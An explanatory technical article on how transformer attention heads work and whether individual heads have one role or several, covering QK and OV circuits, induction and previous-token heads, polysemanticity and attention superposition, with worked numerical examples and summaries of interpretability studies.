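# Attention heads with several roles, and behaviours spread across several heads

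## What does an attention head do, and what counts as one role?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current large language models. Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel, and the heads carry information from one word of a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, often describe a model by assigning each head one role, such as attending to the previous word or continuing a phrase that occurred earlier. This description can fail because one head may do several unrelated things, or because one behaviour may depend on several heads.

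### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one running vector for each position in the text, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so the vector at a position equals the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into a score, or logit, for every token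 in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

Attention layers and feed-forward layers (MLPs) alternate along the residual stream. The MLPs process each position separately. Only the attention layers let the vector at one position affect the vector at another, so any effect of an earlier word on a prediction must pass through at least one attention head.

### The attention layer as a sum over heads

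Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, laid the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplied the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, let each head multiply by its own block, and add up the results. The numbers come out the same, and the layer now reads as a sum of independent parts. Let X be the table of residual-stream vectors, with one row per token and d columns. A layer with H heads adds to the stream

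$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h \, X \, W_{OV}^h$$

where A^h is the attention pattern of head h, a table with one row and one column per token:

$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X \, W_{QK}^h \, X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

The two matrices are products of the head's four smaller ones. The query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, each turn a residual-stream vector into a short vector of length d_head. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, so W_QK = W_Q W_K^T. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to one. In a language model that predicts the next token, a mask first sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so those positions get no weight. The value weights W_V and the output weights W_O determine what the head adds. W_V compresses the vector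 at the attended position to length d_head and W_O expands it to length d, so W_OV = W_V W_O.

Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by the square root of d_head because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights. Elhage and colleagues leave the factor out, which doesn't affect the theory because the weights can absorb a constant. The formula above also omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each layer.

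W_QK is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_OV is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from there. These two functions are separate. Elhage and colleagues consider running an attention-only model (one without MLPs) on a text, storing all the attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because softmax was the only nonlinear step and its outputs are now constants. So if two later positions give the same weight to the same earlier token, the head adds the same vector from that token at both, however much the two positions otherwise differ.

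Each head is also narrow. W_QK and W_OV are d × d matrices, but both act through a space of only d_head dimensions, so neither can have a rank above d_head, which is often 64 or 128. The original transformer had a 512-dimensional stream and eight 64-dimensional heads in each layer, so each head could copy at most 64 independent directions out of 512. That still gives a head plenty of room to move more than one kind of information.

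### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the residual stream has two dimensions and the head has d_head = 1. The three tokens have the vectors (2, 3) for "Maria", (0, −1) for "said" and (1, 0) for "she". The query and key weights both pick out the first coordinate, the value weights pick out the second, and the output weights put the result back into the second.

At "she" the query is 1. The keys of the three tokens are 2, 0 and 1, so the scores are also 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and dividing gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The same steps at the other positions, with later tokens masked, complete the attention pattern:

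| Position | Weight on "Maria" | Weight on "said" | Weight on "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "said" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "she" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The values of the three tokens are 3, −1 and 0. Their weighted sum at "she" is 0.67 × 3 − 0.09 × 1 + 0.24 × 0, or about 1.9, and most of it comes from "Maria". The head adds (0, 1.9) to the stream there, which changes the vector for "she" from (1, 0) to (1, 1.9).

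In the row for "said", the query is 0, so every token gets the same score, but the weights must still add up to one. This happens constantly in real heads. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads often use certain tokens as a resting place when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vectors at those tokens are small, so a large attention weight there moves very little. Anyone who infers a head's job from its raw attention pattern can therefore mistake the resting place for the job. To account for the small value vectors, Elhage and colleagues display patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

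### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs. Possible features include "the current token is a newline" and "this line ends in an 'ee' sound". A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which makes individual coordinates hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting heads, uses a related kind of dictionary with ten million features to break down attention scores in the model Claude Haiku 3.5.

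A circuit is a part of the model's computation that accounts for some behaviour, drawn as a graph. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways of drawing it, one with features as the nodes and one with components such as whole heads. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a single head are a narrower use of the word.)

Researchers test whether a head matters by changing its output and measuring the effect on the model's prediction. Ablation removes the head's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, researchers might run the model on a sentence with a different name, then insert a head's output from that run into the original run to see whether the prediction changes to match. The result of an ablation can depend on which of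 the head's effects are removed. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly report a version that removes a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but preserves its effect on where those heads attend. A head that matters only because it affects where a later head attends would appear unimportant under that test.

### How heads got their names

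Researchers have assigned roles to attention heads since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues published attention patterns from their translation model, including those of two heads that attended sharply from "its" to the word's apparent antecedent, and wrote that the heads "clearly learned to perform different tasks".

The most important role names here came four years later, from Elhage and colleagues' study of two-layer attention-only models. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, it attends to the old B and raises the probability that B comes next. The induction head depends on the previous-token head, which has already added the information "preceded by A" at the position of the old B. The induction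 head's key at that position includes this information, so the query from the current A matches it, and the OV circuit then copies B.

Olsson and colleagues turned this description into a measurement. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens, repeat it, and call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out the ordinary statistics of English as an explanation for this behaviour.

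Researchers later named many more kinds of head. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) mentions heads for rare words, syntax and truthfulness. Zheng and colleagues sorted the heads that other groups had reported into four stages, from recalling knowledge to preparing the output.

### What a name assumes

Researchers infer every such name from a sample. They see a head do something on one kind of input, then use the name to describe the head on all inputs. Elhage and colleagues looked at attention patterns on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but warned that a single text could not give much confidence about the heads in general. They then ran a harder test on random sequences. Random sequences are also just one kind of input, so the test can show that a head can do induction, but not what else it does.

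In a comment contributed to the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported a test of how well simple attention rules account for what a head does. His group replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones in two-layer attention-only models, and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss (the model's prediction error). For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. So "previous-token head" almost fully described where that head attended, while "induction head" left about a quarter of the effect unexplained, even in the shallowest kind of model that has induction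 heads. The 99% figure could still miss a second behaviour on rare inputs, because loss is an average and such a behaviour would hardly change it.

Larger models give more reason for doubt. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, note that earlier work had mostly studied heads on specific circuits or tasks. Their method works from the weights, without running the model on text, and across six language models it found heads for certain operations that previous studies had missed. Luger and colleagues compared heads on narrow tasks with the same heads on a broad sample of data, and concluded that the behaviour on the full distribution "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". One head known for tracking the width of lines of text also had unrelated uses.

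### One role or several?

The number of roles a head has depends on how finely we describe them, and the weights do not determine how fine the description should be. Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One copies repeated text literally, one helps to translate between English, French and German, and one matches abstract patterns such as "a month, then an animal". All three pass the random-token test, though the translation head scores only 0.20 for copying, against 0.89 for the literal copier. Olsson and colleagues suggest that translating and copying may be a single role for the translation head. If its rule is to find something similar to the current token and produce something similar to what followed, then literal repetition is the special case in which "similar" means "identical", which they describe as translation from English into English.

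Classification schemes run into the same difficulty. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) sorts heads into previous-token, induction and "multigram" types, and by the end of training these types account for almost all the tokens examined for each head. The multigram type includes matching brackets, fixed phrases and phrases with gaps, so a head that handles both brackets and fixed phrases has one role in this scheme but would have two in a finer one. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey that covers work on the older model BERT, describes a method with an adjustable threshold for how strictly a head must fit a role. It also reports that the heads that fit syntactic roles were local heads too, attending to nearby words. These heads may still have only one job, because grammatically related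 words are often next to each other and a head that just attends to neighbouring words could receive both labels.

The hardest case so far is a head that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On broader data it also acts in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case its OV circuit copies the content stored at the attended position, but different features drive its attention. For example, the query feature for multiple choice never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. One can call this a single role, "find the content marked as relevant and copy it", or many roles that share a template. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single role, partly because the head's key weights map several of these "relevant content" features close together although the features are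 nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. They are not fully convinced, mainly because "copies relevant content" is so loose that almost any example can be made to fit. With a more precise description, they could check every example in the data against it and look for exceptions.

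## How does a head with many roles differ from a role spread over many heads?

Given an agreed list of the roles that an attention layer performs, a polysemantic head performs two or more unrelated roles from the list on different inputs, whereas one description fits everything a monosemantic head does. A distributed behaviour is one that several heads contribute to. A layer can have polysemantic heads, distributed behaviours, or both.

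Attention superposition is a narrower idea, in which a layer implements more attention behaviours than it has heads by overlapping them across heads. Neither a polysemantic head nor a distributed behaviour is enough to establish it, though researchers sometimes take either as evidence. The reason is easier to see in the setting where the word "superposition" first became common, which didn't involve heads.

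### Superposition of features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n, so a layer can give many more than n features their own directions. However, these features interfere with each other. When one is active, the activation vector also has a small component along the directions of others, as if those were slightly active too.

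This cost is low when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely coincide. It also helps if a nonlinear step follows that can remove small errors. Elhage and colleagues tested both conditions with a small network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

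Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a constant that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never helps, because the interference adds more error than storing the extra features removes.

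We can also test for superposition by checking whether the matrix WᵀW, which contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions, has an inverse. If it doesn't, the representation is in superposition, and some combination of features cancels out completely, so the layer can't represent it.

A neuron is one coordinate of an MLP layer, so a layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic when features don't outnumber them. For example, two features can lie diagonally across two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions are perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues treat this misalignment between features and neurons as a separate cause of polysemanticity.

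The word "distributed" is just as ambiguous. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) considers how a few neurons might represent coloured shapes. In what Olah calls composition, a "green" neuron and a "square" neuron can fire together for a green square, so the object is distributed over two neurons but each neuron has a single meaning. In superposition, each coloured shape can have its own arbitrary pattern over four neurons, which allows 16 patterns but leaves the individual neurons without any clear meaning. The two strategies compete for the same space, because m on-off neurons can store only m features that combine freely, but exponentially many that never occur together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also classes superposition as one subtype of distributed representation.

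### How one head can keep its roles apart

Luger and colleagues argue that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it fires equally for two unrelated inputs, it adds the same vector both times, and later layers need other neurons to tell the two cases apart. Luger and colleagues call this "superposition by definition". A head's output can vary over a space of up to d_head dimensions, so the head can write its roles along different directions, and later layers can tell them apart without using other heads.

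A hypothetical head with d_head = 2 can have two roles that don't interfere with each other. At verbs it attends to the most recent person's name, and inside brackets it attends to the opening bracket. Its value weights turn a name into (1, 0) and an opening bracket into (0, 1), and its output weights send the two coordinates to perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. A later layer can take the dot product of the head's output with each vector, getting 1 and 0 in the name role and 0 and 1 in the bracket role.

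Now suppose the head acquires a third role: inside lists, it attends to the last bullet point. The third direction has to lie in the same plane as the other two, so the three can't all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The dot products are then

$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

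Each row adds up to zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the three roles are in superposition. When the head performs the name role alone, the later layer gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros and leaves the right answer.

A verb inside brackets causes difficulty because it triggers two roles at once. If the head splits its attention evenly between the name and the bracket, its output is the average of their two vectors, and the dot products are 0.25 for the name, 0.25 for the bracket and −0.5 for the third role. With perpendicular directions, the name and the bracket would each score 0.5, which is still less than either would score alone, because the attention weights must add up to one. If all three roles occur together with equal weight, the output is zero. Elhage and colleagues found the same triangle in their toy networks, where each of the three features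 gets two thirds of a dimension by their measure.

A real head has far more than two dimensions, but some roles use many of them. Signalling that a bracket is open takes only one dimension, while copying an arbitrary earlier word takes many. Two roles that each need 40 dimensions would overlap in a 64-dimensional head, just as three one-dimensional roles overlap in a plane. So whether a head has run out of room depends on how many dimensions each role needs as well as the number of roles.

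The same limit applies to the QK circuit. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a preliminary study of a head that must match query features with key features. W_QK equals a sum of at most d_head terms, each linking one query direction to one key direction. When there were more pairs of features than terms, most terms still handled a single feature, and the features that had to share a term mostly shared the weakest one. The head cannot distinguish features that share a term, so it can wrongly match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another.

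The claim about neurons needs some qualification. A polysemantic neuron does need something to separate its meanings, but this need not be another neuron. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a one-layer model, trained to have few active neurons, in which one neuron fired mainly for three unrelated kinds of input, including "it" followed by "'s" and "many" or "some" followed by "of". No other neuron fired to separate the cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because its output also depended on what was already in the residual stream. In a second model, the MLP's output replaced the stream. There, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used this difference in strength to predict continuations such as "was" or "acy". The three-role head above may not need another head to separate its roles either,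 since the stream at a verb may already contain the information that the token is a verb.

Whether two features lying diagonally across two neurons count as superposition depends on the definition. They would for Luger and colleagues, because later layers need both neurons to tell the features apart. They would not under the test in *Toy Models of Superposition*, because there are no more features than dimensions. Heads still differ from neurons under either definition, because a head has many output directions available where a neuron has only one.

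### How several heads can share a behaviour without superposition

Imagine a layer with four heads that all attend to the previous token. The behaviour is distributed, but this could reflect quite different arrangements.

Each head might supply part of a signal. If a later layer needs a signal of strength 1 along some direction, four heads could supply 0.25 each. Ablating one head would reduce the signal to 0.75, and the behaviour would weaken a little more with each further head removed.

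The four heads might instead duplicate the work, each supplying the full signal of 1. If anything above 1 makes no difference to the later layer, ablating any single head changes nothing. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that none mattered, although ablating all four would destroy the behaviour.

The heads might instead copy different information about the previous token. If the residual stream has 512 dimensions and each head can copy 64 of them, four heads that copy different parts can copy 256 in total. One head might copy the token's spelling and another its grammatical class. Ablating a head would then remove one kind of information and leave the rest intact.

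In all three arrangements the layer has one behaviour and four heads, and "previous-token head" is an accurate name for each head. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found weak signs of a wider payload in a small language model. They prefer to reserve "attention head superposition" for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it distributes them across, and they note that this might not happen in general. None of the three arrangements meets that definition. Four heads with two private roles each would not meet it either, because the layer would have eight roles but would not distribute any of them across heads.

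Two heads and three behaviours are enough for a case that does qualify. Suppose each head can write along just one direction, and attends to an irrelevant token when it has nothing to move. Head 1 writes alone for the name role, head 2 writes alone for the bracket role, and both write for the bullet role. Head 1's output is the same in the name and bullet roles, so telling them apart requires checking head 2. Ablating head 2 during the bullet role produces exactly the output of the name role, so one behaviour replaces another. If the heads were only sharing the work of a single behaviour, the ablation would just weaken it. When the name and bracket roles occur together, later layers receive the signal for a bullet. The scheme therefore works only if the two rarely occur together, which is the same sparsity condition as before. Anthropic trained a toy model of this general kind, with five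 behaviours in two heads.

### The dispute over the word

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "attention superposition" much more broadly in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They apply it to a layer in which elementary pieces of attention computation spread over several heads and single heads contain several pieces. Their first evidence is polysemantic heads, such as heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms. On Luger and colleagues' account, these heads show superposition only if their roles overlap in the output, or if later layers need other heads to separate the roles. He, Wang and colleagues also found a piece of induction behaviour, specific to the word "you", to which two heads contributed almost equally. Both heads perform induction in general, so they could be dividing the work or duplicating it.

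In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues equate superposition with being spread across heads, and they report "significant evidence of attention superposition". Their main reason is that an approximation of the layer became less accurate and harder to interpret when they tied each attention feature to one head. Luger and colleagues, at the same company, later wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because Luger and colleagues count only behaviour that is hard to interpret in any individual head and becomes clear only when one looks at a few heads together. They exclude a known group of heads that jointly determine where to break a line of text, because each of those heads makes sense on its own.

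The stricter usage of "superposition" is more useful because it separates two situations in which a head-by-head description must be corrected differently. When heads merely share a behaviour, a researcher can keep their names and add the missing heads to the list. Under superposition, naming individual heads will mislead even if the list is complete.

Having more behaviours than heads differs from having more features than dimensions, because each head has many dimensions. Five one-dimensional behaviours spread over four 64-dimensional heads would occupy very few of the 256 available dimensions, so their outputs need not interfere. The heads would run out of attention patterns first. Each head has only one pattern on a given text, so five behaviours that need five different patterns at once would have only four available.

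Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their own clearest polysemantic head, the one that tracks line width, involves superposition. They suggest trying to replace it with three heads that each perform one of its roles and together reproduce its output. Success would confirm that the head is polysemantic, but superposition could still be involved. Settling that takes further observations:

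| Case | Roles per head | Heads per role | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic heads, no superposition | Several | One | A head's roles have separable output directions, and later layers can tell them apart from that head's output alone |
| Distributed behaviour, no superposition | One | Several | Each head makes sense alone, and ablating some of them weakens the behaviour, removes part of its content or changes nothing |
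| Both, no superposition | Several | Several | Each head splits into parts with one role each, and each part makes sense without the other heads |
| Attention superposition | Several | Several | The behaviours outnumber the heads that share them, one head's output fits several behaviours, and ablating a head can make one behaviour look like another |

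## Does a head's variety lie in where it looks or in what it moves?

A head can be polysemantic in its QK circuit, if unrelated rules determine where it attends, or in its OV circuit, if it does unrelated things with what it attends to. The two circuits have different limits because the OV circuit receives no information about why the head attended.

### One attended token, one effect

The current position affects what a head adds only through the attention weights, as the thought experiment with frozen attention patterns showed. It can therefore scale an attended token's contribution but can't change its direction.

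In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues show what this means for attention-only models with one layer. The heads in such a model implement skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "A earlier, B now, so predict C". For example, after "keep" and then "in", the next word may well be "mind", as in "keep it in mind". After "keep" and then "at", it may be "bay". A head's effect on a possible next token is a product of two factors:

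$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

The attended token is a, the current token is b and the possible next token is c. The QK circuit gives a factor that depends on a and b, and the OV circuit gives a factor that depends on a and c, so no factor contains both b and c.

Suppose that a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Suppose also that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". With these invented numbers, the head adds:

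| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head raises both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", but it also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Other numbers would not fix this, because the product of the two correct entries (2.0 × 1.2) always equals the product of the two wrong ones (1.5 × 1.6). If the correct entries stay the same, shrinking one wrong entry makes the other grow. Other words in the text can draw attention away from "keep" and reduce all the entries in a row, but "mind" and "bay" still rise in the ratio 4 to 3.

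Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and often found them in the weights of trained models, though they think the arrangement probably helps the models overall. Other parts of a model can partly correct the errors. In a one-layer model, the direct path from the current token to the prediction could make "bay" less likely after every "in", and a second head could take over one of the phrases. Adding layers doesn't remove the head's own limit. In a deeper model, the vector at "keep" contains more context, but nothing from "in" or "at", because the mask blocks information from later tokens, so any correction has to happen at the position of "in" or "at".

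The error occurs only when two roles attend to the same content but need different outputs. Copying avoids this, because a head that raises the probability of whatever word it attends to needs the same output for that word every time. One head can therefore copy words it attends to for many unrelated reasons, with little error.

Copying is also very common. Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model do a significant amount of it. They based the estimate on the eigenvalues of each head's full OV circuit, which maps tokens to logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The measure isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some attended tokens, but the result agreed with their reading of the weights.

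### Several matching rules in one score

The QK circuit has more freedom, because it receives information from both positions. Suppose the vector at the current position is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the vector at an earlier position is a sum of features g_j with strengths b_j. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score before softmax is

$$x_q W_{QK} x_k^{\top} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \left( f_i W_{QK}\, g_j^{\top} \right)$$

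If feature i is present at the current token and feature j at an earlier one, their term changes the score by the amount in brackets times the strengths of the two features. Real feature dictionaries don't capture all of each vector, so the score also includes terms for the part left over.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this expansion to Claude Haiku 3.5. In one example, the text mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two separate matches directed attention to the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the current position matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the earlier one, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the current position matched the same feature at the earlier one. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

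In simplified numbers, the bracketed terms might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the two query features and the columns are the two key features. A head with only one dimension could not produce this table, because the products of the two diagonals would have to be equal, as in the "keep" example, and 3 × 2 does not equal 0 × 0. Two dimensions are enough. A head with 64 can keep many matching rules apart in its QK circuit, but their contributions all add up to one score, and the OV circuit treats "Sue" the same way whichever rule contributed most.

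Kamath and colleagues also found that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates tendencies of this kind from the rest by splitting each query and key vector into its mean and a part specific to the token. Combining the mean query with the specific key shows which tokens a head favours whatever the current token is, while combining the two specific parts shows which particular pairs of tokens it favours. On an example text, only a few pairs of features interacted strongly.

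These expansions of a score don't by themselves show that the model uses the separate rules. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested two rules by intervening in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They told the model which of nine labelled boxes held each of nine objects, then asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head could find the label by the object's identity or by its place in the order, since the second object goes with the second box.

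Lee and colleagues isolated each rule by comparing the average product of queries and keys when one property matched with the average when it didn't, while controlling for the other property. The difference gives the directions the head uses to match that property. Order took up two or three dimensions, and identity usually nine or ten. They then swapped the keys' components along these directions between the correct box and another box. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The head therefore has two matching rules for finding the same label, and it moves the label in the same way under both.

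An induction head can have many rules for matching queries to keys. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, an informal study, examined one such head in a two-layer attention-only model and found pairs of features that meant roughly "I am X" in the query and "I follow X" in the key, where X was a single token or a group of related ones. On a text containing "Mr and Mrs Dursley", the reconstructed attention gave a probability of 0.88 to the correct continuation of the name after a later "D". Removing the feature "I follow D" reduced this to 0.008, while keeping only that feature left it at 0.78. On repeated random tokens, removing it damaged induction on "D" much more than on other tokens, so researchers can remove one matching rule and leave the others mostly working.

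Jermyn and colleagues found less literal rules when they trained features to reproduce attention patterns. Some features matched surnames, some matched syllables in words that begin with C or K, and some matched words for directions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced attention, however many features were available. That isn't a reliable count of the rules in the model, because the features reproduced the original patterns accurately only when too many were used at once.

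### Heads that match many things and move them in one way

An induction head for poetry differs from literal induction in where it looks, but not in what it moves. Luger and colleagues found that this head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended strongly from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The main feature on the query side was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and on the key side it was a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the OV circuit took the information that the attended token was a line break and raised the probability of another line break.

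The same head also performs ordinary induction on repeated words, so it matches identical words as well as words that sound alike. Other heads that Luger and colleagues examined match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. A test for induction that uses only repeated tokens will miss these matches, even though the heads copy in the same way.

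Some heads convey information largely by whether they attend at all. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow and whether a banana is red. One group of heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted. Another group, which they call discordance heads, attended when the two did not fit. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in the concordance heads, and the OV circuit added features for a plausible property. In the discordance heads, "red" and "banana" raised the score, and the OV circuit added features for a discordant statement.

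Changing the colour features in the queries of these heads from "yellow" to "red" flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check sums. For "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers five apart matched the "5". Colours and sums share hardly any query or key features, but in both cases the heads signal whether two things are consistent. Kamath and colleagues say they still need to establish which properties the heads can check and exactly what the OV circuit uses as input.

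### A head that attends to the odd one out

Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends mainly between places, and sometimes between people and teams. Luger and colleagues could not see a rule in its attention patterns, so they wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. In a list of countries described as European, the head attended from "Europe" to "Zambia". They then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

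The explanation lies in the query and key weights. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, and subtracted the average from each. They measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the query and key weights act, the average similarity between a country and its own cities is +0.17, so the weights reverse its sign.

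So the head attends to the foreign city because the native cities have lower scores, and the foreign city doesn't need to match the country in any positive way. Suppose the four native cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0, and ignore the other tokens. The exponentials are 0.135 for each native city and 1 for the foreign one, so the attention weights are about 0.09 for each native city and 0.65 for the foreign one.

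The rule was harder to recognise in real text. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The vector at "a" contained features for Zambia because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written those features there. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, and the median for the other African countries was 0.27.

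The features show that suppression within a set accounts for at least part of the head's behaviour on both places and the word "a", which we might have counted as two roles from the tokens alone. Suppression doesn't account for everything the head does. Luger and colleagues also found strong examples that had nothing to do with places, and others in which all the places came from one region and none was the odd one out. The 98% result establishes the mechanism on sentences built to bring it out, but gives little evidence of how much of the head's ordinary behaviour it covers.

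### One place to look and a wide payload

A previous-token head has the opposite balance. In the ideal case, it always attends to the previous token and moves a lot of information about it. It applies the same W_OV whether that token is a title, a bracket or half of a long word, and later heads can use different parts of the result. In the "Aunt" example, Kamath and colleagues found previous-token heads that turned an "Aunt" feature at one position into a "last token was Aunt" feature at the next, which induction can use.

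This wide payload doesn't make the head polysemantic on the OV side, because "copy information about the previous token" describes all of it. The head would be polysemantic if it copied most words but did something unrelated when it attended to, say, a bracket. We can't tell which is the case from the number of dimensions in the payload. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow payloads, such as those of skip-trigrams, and broad ones, such as those of copying. They grouped learned features that shared an attention pattern but moved different information, and found that the group sizes varied smoothly, with no gap between two types.

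The single rule of a previous-token head can also involve many feature pairs. In the small model studied in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, nearly every query and key feature of such a head corresponded to one position in the text. The query feature for position 40 matched the key feature for position 39, and so on through the 128-token context, so more than a hundred matches carried out one simple rule. About ten features did not depend on position. One pair linked beginnings of words such as "scr" and "bl" with endings such as "ist" and "er". Since these pieces of words are usually next to each other, the exceptions may refine the main rule more than they add a new one.

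Real previous-token heads often attend to other tokens too. The head that Bushnaq and colleagues identify as the clearest one in their small language model gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token on average, and it also attends to punctuation and other boundaries. They split the weights of the whole attention layer into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One query piece that was almost always active produced attention to recent tokens when combined with one key piece, and attention to boundaries when combined with another.

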